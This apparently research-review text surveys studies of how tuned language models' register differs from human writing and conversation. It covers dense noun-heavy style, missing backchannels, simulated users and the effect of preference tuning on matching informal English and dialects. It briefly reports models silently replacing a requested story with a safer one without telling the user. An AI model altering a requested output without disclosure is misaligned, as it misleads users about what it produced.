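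> standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of texts)

Suppose a model's continuations score 2 points lower than the human ones, and the differences between the two human parts have a standard deviation of 8:

| Number of texts | Standard error | Normalized shift |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| 676 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.20 | 10.0 |

The model writes the same way in every row, but its score doubles between the first row and the last. Dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.25 in every row, so Cohen's d is easier to compare across studies.

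This doesn't change how models rank within English, because the team divides every model's shift on a dimension by the same number. But it does affect comparisons between languages. The same shift scores about 16% higher in Czech, which has 676 texts, than in English, which has 500.

The number of dimensions also raises the Czech score. To get a model's overall score, the team squares its normalized shifts, adds them up and takes the square root. Czech has eight dimensions and English six, so a model with equal shifts on every dimension would again score about 15% higher in Czech. If the team used all the texts, the two effects together raise the Czech score by about a third.

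The best model in Czech was Claude 3 Opus, with a score close to 40, only slightly better than the worst scores in English. Reducing its score by the amount just calculated gives about 30, which is somewhat better than the worst English scores but still far from the best. So there is probably still a gap between the languages, though it is smaller than in the published scores.

No simple correction makes the scores fully comparable, however, because the Czech dimensions come from different features and the Czech second parts vary in length. Longer passages have steadier feature rates, which would reduce the standard deviation and raise a model's score. The outputs are better evidence that models handle Czech less well. Several models sometimes answered in English or a mixture of languages, and neither version of Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech.

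The Czech results provide almost no evidence about the effects of tuning, because davinci-002 often wrote nonsense in Czech and the only other candidate for a base model, the completion version of GPT-3.5, is a tuned model.

The models did not move consistently along the Czech dimension that runs from spontaneous to prepared language. Most moved towards addressing the reader less and reporting facts rather than attitudes. In English, both changes would lower the score on Biber's first dimension.

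The overall score also doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a model that makes every text too chatty can get the same score as one that makes every text too dense. Llama 3.1's base version ranked first in English because it stayed closest to the human texts, most of which aren't conversational.

### How much does the test itself contribute?

Milička and colleagues gave base and tuned models different inputs. Base models got only the opening of the human text. Tuned models also got an instruction to continue in the same manner and style and to write at least five thousand words. Without an instruction, the tuned models tended to summarize the text or answer questions about it. The length requirement, which base models didn't have, may have led tuned models to pad their prose.

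Instructions can change a model's style. The team also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that ChatGPT used in late 2023. In English, this prompt shifted the model's style a lot, and by similar amounts across kinds of text. With it, the model wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like GPT-3.5 with the short instruction. Part of what people recognize as ChatGPT's style may therefore come from its instructions.

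The completion version of GPT-3.5 is a tuned model that received only the opening of the text, as a base model would. At one setting it did very well, which suggests that some tuned models can keep to a human style when nothing in the input casts them as an assistant. But OpenAI may have tuned this version differently from the chat version, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

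Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, compared 11 models with humans in eight genres, again using Biber's features. The main differences persisted when they prompted the models to write like a human and when they gave them human text to continue. Chat versions of different models also tended to resemble one another. Prompts therefore seem to change the size of the gap between base and tuned models but are unlikely to account for all of it.

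They also found that genre influenced the features more than whether a human or a model had written the text, which is evidence against the idea that all registers collapse into one. A chat model's short story may be too dense for a short story and still look quite different from a research abstract by the same model.

The settings for choosing each next token usually matter less. The most common is temperature. At 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and at 1, it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style, and Rallapalli and colleagues found that the choice of model generally mattered more than the method of picking tokens. An exception is the completion version of GPT-3.5, which did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last in the English ranking at 0, possibly because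 models at 0 sometimes repeat the same sentence over and over, which distorts any count of grammatical features.

The tuned Llama 3.1 also wrote longer texts than the base model. In the English corpus, at a temperature of 1, it wrote about 1,660 words per text, compared with about 900 for the base model. The team notes that models tend to drift from the opening's topic and style as they write more. Unless an analyst first cuts the texts to the same length, some of the tuned model's larger shift could come from the extra length.

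Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, controlled for length by keeping a model's text only if its length was within 20% of the human text's. They tested pairs of base and tuned models from several families, including Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. In all five kinds of writing, human text had the longest word-for-word matches with a huge collection of older text, followed by base models and then tuned models. For news, the average match was 11.7 words for humans, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for tuned ones. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the tuned texts and 9.2% of the base ones.

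These results extend the contrast between base and tuned models well beyond Llama, but they don't measure register, since a text can be easy to detect and still be chatty. The base models may also have had an advantage in the matching test if they had memorized some of the source texts. The prompts differed again, with base models seeing the first 75 to 100 tokens of the human text and tuned models seeing a description of the task and only the first 50 tokens. Anand and colleagues chose these prompts because tuned models add chatbot phrases when they receive bare text and base models do badly with chat instructions. Their comparison shows how each kind of model writes when used in the usual way, rather than how well it can imitate a given author.

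Reinhart and colleagues also lost 3,710 of their 12,000 texts, or 31%. If the models refused mostly when a text was violent, sexual or full of swearing, the losses would fall more heavily on fiction, scripts and casual talk than on research articles. The remaining sample would be tamer than real English, and the study could underestimate how much conversational language tuning removes. Refusals were much rarer in the Czech team's English corpus, at under 2% for every model except GPT-3.5 with the long ChatGPT prompt, which refused 7% of the time. The team also kept texts in which a model had replaced the story with a safer one without notice, and these might differ in register simply because they tell a different story.

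Neither main study separates preference tuning from the rest of post-training.

### Newer models

Most of the models above are now old. GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, though Marklová (2026) says in *Register variation in AI texts* that the Czech team regularly adds new models to its corpora. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and versions of GPT-5.6. In chat, most of the nine stacked more nouns together than film and TV subtitles do, as in Claude Sonnet 5's "horror movie soundtrack generator". They also tended to put more distance between grammatically related words.

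Clark and colleagues tested small Llama and Olmo models in both base and tuned versions, although the base models only wrote essays. Unusual word combinations were rare in the Olmo base model, more common in its chat version, and most common in the version trained to reason at length. To detect these combinations, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which tends to replace odd wording with common wording. The features they measured mostly concern how hard a text is to read, so the results are stronger evidence that tuned models write densely than that they write less like speech.

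### Too little speech to lose

The Czech team's source texts are all written, and most kinds of writing score far below conversation on Biber's first dimension. A model that could no longer write conversation at all might still do well, because the test rarely requires it.

Reinhart and colleagues come closer to conversation by including podcasts and scripts. But podcast speakers know that they have an audience, and scriptwriters compose their dialogue in advance. Neither study includes private conversation, the register at the far end of Biber's scale. The task also differs from ordinary use, since most people ask a tuned model questions rather than give it text to continue. A model that continues a novel in the right style might still answer a question in the prose of a report.

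## Can tuned models write conversation, or speak as a given person, when asked?

Tuned models can write recognizable conversation on request, but researchers who compare it with recordings repeatedly find that the models' turns are usually too long, their grammar is too dense, and they rarely use "uh-huh" or check what the other person meant. When asked to speak as a particular kind of person, the models often go back to sounding like an assistant.

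How a model writes on request matters because a default style is easier to change than an ability. If a model answers questions in report prose but writes convincing conversation when asked, a better instruction may be enough to make its answers conversational. The long ChatGPT system prompt shifted GPT-3.5's style, which shows that instructions can change a model's register, but not that they can make it fully conversational.

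### Describing a situation instead of showing a text

A continuation test can't answer this, because the opening of the human text already shows the model the register. Nieth and colleagues instead gave the model a description of the situation, based on a recording from the Spoken BNC2014, a corpus of transcribed everyday talk. Each prompt described where the speakers were, how they knew each other, what they were doing and what they talked about. It also gave facts such as their age range, gender, dialect, occupation and education. The model then had to write a conversation of at least 400 words.

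The prompts for the other four registers were simpler:

| Register | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract |
| Instructions from wikiHow | Title and headline |
| Stories from an online writing forum | The story idea that another user had posted |
| BBC news | A one-sentence summary |

The seven models were two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, plus Apertus 70B, a model with openly documented training. For each register, the researchers compared 600 texts from each model with 600 human texts written or recorded before ChatGPT's release.

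### Maximum mean discrepancy

A model might use nouns at the average human rate in every text, while people use many in some texts and few in others. Comparing averages would miss this difference, so Nieth and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole collections of texts.

Each text becomes a list of 67 standardized feature rates. A function called a kernel then turns the distance *d* between any two lists into a similarity. The usual form of the kernel they chose is:

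> k(x, y) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. For *m* human texts x and *n* model texts y, the squared MMD is:

> MMD² = (1/m²) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

MMD² is the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the model's texts, minus twice the average similarity between a human text and a model text. If those three averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. If the model wrote exactly as people do, all three averages would be about 0.60 and MMD² would be about 0.

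Two samples of human texts also differ a little by chance. The researchers measured this by repeatedly drawing two separate sets of human texts from the same register. The upper limit of the range was about 0.0025 in every register.

### Conversation was the hardest register

Every model exceeded that limit in every register. The distances were largest for conversation, many times larger than for wikiHow instructions, although the exact ratio means little because the researchers set the bandwidth separately for each register. In a simpler test, a classifier using only the Biber features was also most accurate at distinguishing human from generated text in conversation, at 98.8%, compared with 92.0% to 95.4% in the other registers.

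All seven models were less involved than the real speakers on Biber's first dimension. This comparison wasn't possible in the two main continuation tests, which had no private conversation. The models used more nouns than the speakers, and more of the participial clauses and nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. They also overused pied piping, as in "the friend with whom I'm staying", where most people would say "the friend I'm staying with".

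Some of the distance may come from counting errors, because transcripts contain false starts and repeated words, while generated scripts have few of either. But counting errors wouldn't explain why the models produced pied piping.

Larger models did no better. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research introductions and instructions.

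Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. The main exception was the smaller Llama model, whose stories and news reports became much more human-like. In conversation, the same model did better with one example than with two or three.

The researchers also rewrote the conversation prompt four times, changing its order, tone and phrasing, and the models' ranking stayed the same, so an unlucky choice of words doesn't explain the gap. But none of this shows whether a more specific instruction, such as "keep most turns under ten words", would have worked.

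### More variation than people, in one register

If tuning had pushed all of a model's writing into one register, its texts should vary less than human texts. Nieth and colleagues tested this by adding up the variances of the 67 features. The human total is about 67, because standardizing gives each feature a variance of 1.

The models generally varied less than people in four of the five registers, although two models fell within the human range for research introductions. In the fifth, conversation, they varied more than people. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed register, which would make a model's conversations all look alike.

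The extra variation may not be the kind that people have, though. Each feature is scaled by how much human speakers vary in using it, so a feature they almost never use can have a large effect on the total. Suppose the rate of pied piping has a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000 words in human conversation and 2 in a model's. Its standardized variance would be (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 instead of 1, which alone would raise the total by more than a fifth. A model that sometimes uses bookish grammar in conversation could therefore seem more varied than real speakers. The variances of the individual features would show whether this happened.

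Nieth and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning contributes to the gap, although they had no base models to test this. They note that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people than Llama 3.3, tuned on over 10 million. But the two models also differ in their original training, and conversation was the one register where Apertus didn't have a consistent advantage.

### Fillers and backchannels

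Biber's features leave out much of what makes talk a joint activity. Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) focus on fillers and backchannels in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*. Speakers use fillers such as "uh" to show that they need a moment and want to keep the turn, and listeners use backchannels such as "uh-huh" to show that they are following.

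In their sample dialogues, Llama 3 8B produced hardly any of either until they fine-tuned it on recorded conversations. They describe the original model as pre-trained, so preference tuning is unlikely to be the cause. They explain that language models learn mostly from written text, where these words are rare. A few sample dialogues are weak evidence, but they suggest that tuned models may lack some features of speech because their base models never learned them well.

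Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, tested whether models would use words such as "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" when directly told to. They had models simulate calls from Switchboard, a corpus of phone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. The models simulated 200 calls under each set-up, matching the topics and the speakers' gender, age and education. Some of the prompts explicitly asked for these words.

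| Source of the calls | Words per turn | "Oh" per 100 words | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real callers | 14.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4, not asked for these words | 52.7 | 0.16 | About 0 |
| GPT-4, asked for them | 56.4 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, not asked | 83.6 | 0.07 | About 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, asked | 78.3 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna, asked | 16.7 | 0.35 | About 0 |
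| Wayfarer, asked | 19.1 | 0.29 | About 0 |

The turn lengths and rates cover the main part of each call, after the greetings. With the instruction, GPT-4 went from using "oh" too rarely to using it at about twice the human rate, but the use of "uh-huh" barely changed. When the models wrote "uh-huh", they often continued with a full turn, whereas a real listener usually says it alone and lets the other person go on.

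Vicuna and Wayfarer, smaller models tuned for chat and role play, came much closer to human turn lengths than GPT-4 and Claude did. But they wrote each call in one go, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request. This could explain some of the difference, because a model asked for a single turn may treat it as a complete answer.

The simulated callers were also too agreeable. GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" under the basic prompt. GPT-4 and Claude repeated the grammar of the previous turn about twice as much as real callers did, and their repetition increased as the call went on, which didn't happen in the real calls. The models also followed social scripts too reliably. Nearly all their calls included "how are you", compared with under 30% of the real ones.

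### The right number in the wrong places

People don't place fillers at random, so a count alone can't show whether a model uses them as people do. *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models* (Silem, Fleig and colleagues, 2025) uses one measure to count filled pauses and another to check which kinds of word come before them. The second measure gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the pattern matches human speech.

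A small French model shows why both frequency and placement need to be measured. Before any training on speech, filled pauses made up 4.1% of its words, close to the 3.3% in the human reference recordings, but its placement score was only 0.25. After fine-tuning on recorded conversations, the frequency was slightly further from the reference, at 4.8%, but the placement score rose to 0.80.

Fine-tuning also made the model overuse short responses such as "yeah", which made up 42% of its turns, twice the rate in the recordings it had learned from. These models are old and small, so the numbers are weak evidence about current assistants, but the two measures would work equally well on newer ones.

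Developers of voice systems often add fillers by asking a model to rewrite written dialogue. *DuplexGen* (2026) used this method, and the rewritten user turns contained fillers about as often as Switchboard but had fewer repetitions. The developers accepted this because they wanted to study turn-taking, and too much stumbling could distract from it. They compared how often these features occurred, but not whether they occurred in natural places.

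### Who can tell?

In a second experiment, Mayor and colleagues showed people an excerpt from one transcript and asked whether humans or bots had produced it. With excerpts of at least 400 words, people judged 64% of the real calls and 29% of the simulated ones to be human. With excerpts of only four turns, the figures were 44% and 38%, a difference too small to be reliable. When the excerpt was the opening of a real call, people judged it to be human only 29% of the time.

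Matching a few counts, such as turn length, isn't enough to make a conversation convincing. Vicuna and Wayfarer came closest to real callers on turn length, but their long excerpts fooled the fewest people, at 18% and 16%.

Using another language model as the judge is even riskier. *Spoken DialogSum* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to rewrite written dialogues in a spoken style and add backchannels. GPT-4o mini then rated the rewritten dialogues 4.81 for "oral naturalness" and real Switchboard calls 4.25. A developer who relied on these scores would conclude that the rewritten dialogues were more natural than real calls.

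### Checking what the other person means

People in conversation also make sure they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. They ask what someone meant, ask for more detail, or say that they've understood. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave models the beginnings of written chats about emotional support, language teaching and charity donations. Each model wrote the helper's, teacher's or persuader's next message, and the researchers compared it with the real one.

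On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. In the support chats, 28% of the human helpers' messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's. The humans asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to do more of this, its rate of follow-up questions rose to 42%, well above the human rate. They also measured how often the questions came at the same points in the chat as a person's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. The instruction therefore improved the timing of follow-up questions somewhat but made the model ask too many, and it didn't improve the timing of clarification questions at all.

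Shaikh and colleagues also followed a small open model, Mistral 7B, through fine-tuning and then DPO. Its agreement with the human helpers on when to use these acts showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell as DPO continued. The final model asked fewer follow-up questions than the fine-tuned one but more often acknowledged what people had said. In this case, preference tuning seems to have affected the timing of these acts more consistently than their number.

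Newer models have similar trouble with friction between speakers. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 thirty turns from a real meeting or debate and asked for the next thirty. The models' continuations had far fewer interruptions, evasive answers, repetitions and similar behaviours than the real ones. When the prompt listed these behaviours and asked for them at the rate seen in the earlier turns, the models produced too many. Fine-tuning on human conversations also led to too much repetition and redundancy.

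The evidence is stronger for interruptions than for misunderstandings, because human annotators agreed well on what counted as an interruption but hardly at all on what counted as a misunderstanding. Kamoi and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to detect these behaviours. In a sample of 1,080 turns, the annotators found about 33 interruptions on average and o4-mini found 12. If most of the missed interruptions were in the human transcripts, the real gap between human and model-written conversation is larger than reported.

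### Playing the user

Developers often test a chatbot by having a second model play the user, so a poor imitation of users can distort the test. For *Real or Robotic?* (2024), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues gave nine models a real person's first message to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply, and asked them to write the person's next message. They tried dozens of prompts and compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

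Twelve people who hadn't written the originals also did the task. Their results are a useful comparison because nobody could predict a stranger's next message exactly. The models did about as well as these people on vocabulary, meaning and style, but worse on grammar. The models were also bad at ending conversations at the right point, and continued between 87% and 99% of them. The choice of prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

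Most of the measures were correlations, which show, for example, whether the model's messages got longer when the real users' messages did. A model that always wrote ten times as much as the user would still get a perfect correlation for length. A model could therefore do well on these measures by tracking differences between users, while sounding nothing like any of them. In the version published in 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that models cover only a narrow range of human dialogue, because they do better with people who already write like a model.

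Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, took a different approach and trained a model to be the user. They started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned it on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, rewarding it for predicting the person's messages instead of the chatbot's. It also received a short summary of what the person wanted. They compared the result, UserLM-8b, with ordinary assistants told to act as users:

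| Measure | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of human authorship, according to the detector Pangram | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Variety of words across first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Stays in the user's role when the chatbot asks for the answer | 39% | 94% | Not measured |

In the last test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o usually dropped the user role and tried to answer. Naous and colleagues point out that detectors like Pangram mainly look for the typical style of assistants. A high score therefore shows that UserLM-8b doesn't sound like an assistant, but not necessarily that it sounds like a user.

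In one experiment, they repeated the user training on the same data but started from the tuned versions of the same Llama models instead of the base versions. The resulting models predicted real users' messages less well. The experiment can't show which stage of tuning caused the difference.

Before any user training, however, the tuned 8B model predicted users' messages better than the base model did. This may be because tuning had already exposed it to the chat format. A base model therefore doesn't necessarily imitate users better, even if it's a better starting point for training a model to do so.

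The choice of simulator affected how capable the chatbot seemed. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more, but it also added demands that weren't in the original task in 44% of cases. Real users do change their minds, but without a test of them on the same tasks, it's hard to know how much of the drop comes from realistic behaviour and how much from a small model's mistakes.

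Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) found in *SpokenUS* that models that produce speech directly also slip into the assistant's role, sometimes offering help when they were supposed to be asking for it. Their own simulator can interrupt, hesitate and correct itself, and human raters preferred it to five of these models. But it learned much of its hesitation from written dialogues to which a language model had added fillers and restarts, mostly near details such as names and numbers, where people tend to stumble.

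### Does a persona sound like the person?

Imitating a specific person is harder than imitating users in general. Kirilloff, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT imitate ten well-known nineteenth-century authors and compared its paragraphs with the originals. A classifier easily distinguished the imitations from the originals. ChatGPT wrote longer, more complex sentences and overused features that readers might consider literary. It also wrote about women when imitating female authors, and about men when imitating male ones, more consistently than the authors did.

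A model can get a persona wrong by exaggerating a difference in how that person speaks, as well as by erasing it. Register methods can detect both errors if they compare the model with real people in the same situation. For a model playing a teenager in a chat, a fair comparison would use a teenager's messages to a friend rather than school essays.

Suppose four people chat with friends, and three models each play all four of them. These invented scores are on Biber's first dimension, where higher means more involved:

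| | Real person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 42 | 23 | 54 | 30 |
| Ben | 36 | 22 | 39 | 24 |
| Chloe | 30 | 21 | 27 | 42 |
| Dev | 24 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| **Average score** | 33 | 21.5 | 33 | 33 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 18 | 3 | 42 | 18 |
| **Average distance from the real person** | – | 11.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

Model A makes everyone sound less conversational and almost identical. Model B gets the average right and puts the four people in the right order, but exaggerates their differences, making Ana too chatty and Dev too stiff. Model C has the right average and range, but the scores go to the wrong people, an error that the average and range alone would not reveal.

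The distances also need a human baseline, because the way a person talks varies from one chat to the next. If two chats by the same person typically differ by 5 points, even an excellent imitation will be about 5 points off. All three models here are further off than that. A proper test would also need far more than four people, with many messages pooled for each.

The individual features matter here too, since a friend who uses a lot of contractions may get the same score as one who asks a lot of questions.

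Given enough texts, MMD would catch the mistakes of Models A and B, but it would miss Model C's because it compares one pool of texts with another without accounting for who is supposed to have produced each one. Nieth and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether a model given a 70-year-old's details sounds more like that speaker than like a 20-year-old. Their materials could help answer this, since each generated conversation comes from the description of a real one. A researcher could compare each conversation with its original, then check whether older and younger speakers differ as much in the models' versions as in the recordings.

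## Which stage of training causes the change?

In the most detailed study of the separate training stages, preference tuning made open models adapt less to informal English. But that study measured how much the models' replies change with the user's style, not how dense the replies are. Nobody appears to have published a Biber analysis of one model after each stage, so it's still unclear how much of the noun-heavy style comes from preference tuning.

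### Comparing neighbouring checkpoints

Few developers of open models release a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for every training stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo as an exception.

Without versions of a model saved after each stage of training, researchers can easily attribute a change to the wrong stage. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of why chatbots use so many em dashes, describes a tendency in base models as "pre-RLHF", but those models haven't had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) either.

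Ai2, the institute behind OLMo and Tülu, also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can change one part of the training and compare the result with the official checkpoint. Without such an experiment, a difference between neighbouring checkpoints reflects the combined effect of everything in a stage, including its data and settings. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that comparing neighbouring checkpoints doesn't isolate a single training objective.

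A stage may also include more training than its name suggests. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, explain that SFT for the chat version of Olmo 3 started from a version that Ai2 had already fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning. The step from base to SFT for this model therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

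"Preference" can be misleading too, because the preferences may not come from people. Slides from the RLHF Book show that GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. They also describe delta learning, a simpler method that uses no judge and labels a larger model's answer as preferred over a smaller model's. Olmo 3 used pairs of this kind, and its chat version also used pairs judged by a GPT model. Findings from these models are about DPO on such data and may not hold for RLHF with human raters.

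### How to measure whether a reply matches the user

Kou and colleagues followed ten lineages: four sizes of OLMo 2, two of Olmo 3, two of Tülu 2, one of Tülu 3, and Zephyr 7B. Their 287 requests asked for things like advice, explanations and creative writing. Besides the informal and formal versions, they wrote each request in Nigerian Pidgin and six varieties of English: Standard American, British, Australian, African American, Appalachian and Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish).

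They made these versions with rules and word lists, keeping the content the same. In one African American English request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", where the Standard English version has "keeps". Every checkpoint answered each version several times.

To score the replies, they first calculated the density of a variety's features in each text:

> density = features used ÷ (features used + places where the writer used the standard form instead)

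They then compared the replies with the requests:

> convergence ratio = (average density in replies to the variety − average density in replies to Standard English) ÷ (average density in requests in the variety − average density in requests in Standard English)

A model could seem to match its user just by repeating the question, so the researchers ignored quotations and any run of four or more words that also appeared in the request.

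Here is an invented example in which contractions are the only informal feature and all the texts in each row are pooled:

| Texts | Contractions | Places with the full form | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal requests | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Standard requests | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Replies to informal requests | 33 | 117 | 0.22 |
| Replies to standard requests | 24 | 126 | 0.16 |

The ratio is (0.22 − 0.16) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, so the replies changed a tenth as much as the requests did. A ratio of 1 would mean they changed equally, and a ratio of 0 would mean the user's style made no difference to the replies.

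A model that used contractions in 90% of the possible places with every user would score 0, and so would a model that never used any. The ratio therefore measures adaptation to the user, and it can fall without the replies becoming less conversational.

Some features could appear in too few places in a typical reply, so for British and Australian spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, the researchers used the number of features per 100 words instead of density.

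### Informal English loses out at the preference stage

Between SFT and DPO, matching of informal English fell in all ten lineages. These are the ratios for six of them, where "final" means after RLVR:

| Lineage | Informal, after SFT | Informal, after DPO | Informal, final | British spelling, after SFT | British spelling, after DPO | British spelling, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
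| OLMo 2 7B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.130 | 0.085 | 0.094 |

In each of these six, DPO removed more than half of the informal matching left after SFT. There wasn't much to remove, since the SFT models' replies changed at most 8% as much as the requests did. Matching of British spelling also fell during DPO in nine of the ten lineages. RLVR changed no ratio in the table by more than 0.009, so it probably contributed little.

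If the ratio were equally likely to rise or fall in each lineage, it would fall in all ten about once in a thousand times. But the lineages aren't independent. Nine come from Ai2, and some share training data. For example, the preference data for OLMo 2 32B reuse the prompts from the 7B model. The size of the drop also varies. In Tülu 2 13B the ratio went from 0.028 to 0.023, a smaller change than Kou and colleagues sometimes got by sampling a new set of replies from the same models.

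The models still adapted to formal requests after preference tuning. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of 0.141 for formal English, over 15 times its ratio for informal English. It could still become more formal with a formal user, but it hardly adapted to casual users.

Five commercial chatbots, including versions of GPT-5.3 and Claude, had ratios of 0.012 to 0.053 for informal English, similar to those of the tuned open models. Without the chatbots' checkpoints, nobody outside the companies can tell which stage of training caused the change.

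### The base model's score depends on the prompt

Base models have no natural way to answer a request, so the researchers tried three ways of prompting them. They gave each model the request alone and let it continue the text, put the request in the format that the later chat versions use, or set the request in a transcript of "a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant".

The choice between the transcript and the chat format changed the measured effect of SFT. Before SFT, OLMo 2 7B's ratio for informal English was 0.023 with the transcript and 0.413 with the chat format. After SFT it was 0.039. Fine-tuning therefore made the model slightly more responsive to informal English if the transcript is the baseline, but removed nine-tenths of the response if the chat format is.

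The words "helpful assistant" may have been enough to make the base model write like one. The chat format may not have prompted it to answer, so it may have continued in the user's voice. Both explanations are guesses, but if either is right, the score reflects the role the base model wrote in as well as its ability to match a style.

Kou and colleagues count a drop from base to SFT only if it appears with all three prompts. Of the six lineages they tested, three met this standard for informal English and three for British spelling. Differences in prompt format don't affect the comparison between SFT and DPO because both versions use the same chat format. The evidence that preference tuning reduces informal matching is therefore stronger than the evidence about what SFT does or which stage has the larger effect.

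### Dialect grammar was mostly gone before DPO

The base models hardly matched African American English. OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of 0.022 when it continued the bare request and 0.001 with the transcript. After SFT the ratio was close to zero in every lineage, so preference tuning could hardly lower it further.

The rule-made requests may partly explain the low scores. The researchers also tested some of the models on 225 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a human translation into Standard English. With the chat format, the base version of OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of 0.150 on the tweets, compared with 0.017 on the rule-made requests. After SFT, its ratio on the tweets was 0.008. Base models can evidently match the dialect more than the main experiment suggests, at least with some prompts, but the tuned models barely matched it with either set.

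The models could still produce dialect when asked. When a system prompt told OLMo 2 7B that the user was writing in African American English and asked for a reply in the same variety, the DPO version used the dialect's features at 0.567 of the rate found in authentic text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu 3 8B did about as well when asked (0.588), and Olmo 3 7B somewhat worse (0.411). For Singlish, OLMo 2 7B reached only 0.288.

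A vaguer instruction to match the user's style and register raised the ratio from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling, but only from 0.001 to 0.003 for African American English. So the prompt had to name the dialect. The rates count features and don't measure whether a speaker would find the reply natural.

### What the DPO update favours

Two models that answer everyone in Standard English may have learned different things during training. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues measured how DPO changed the probability of replies they had written in advance.

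They took the fine-tuned model's reply to the Standard English request and made a second version with features of the user's variety. For each version, they calculated:

> change = (log-probability after DPO − log-probability before DPO) ÷ number of tokens in the reply

A positive change means that DPO made the reply more likely. They then combined four of these changes:

> matching bonus = (change for the matching reply − change for the standard reply, when the user writes in the variety) − (the same difference, when the user writes in Standard English)

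The second part matters because DPO might make dialect less likely for everybody. Subtracting it leaves only the effect of who is asking. Here is an example with invented changes:

| User's request | Change for the dialect reply | Change for the standard reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | −0.050 | +0.010 | −0.060 |
| Standard English | −0.040 | +0.002 | −0.042 |

The bonus found for OLMo 2 7B is −0.060 − (−0.042) = −0.018 per token, which adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. Relative to its effect for a Standard English user, DPO therefore reduced the odds of a dialect reply to a dialect speaker by a factor of about six (e^1.8 ≈ 6).

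The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten lineages. The bonus for informal English was negative in only six, although the actual replies became less responsive in all ten. The two measures are related but can't replace each other.

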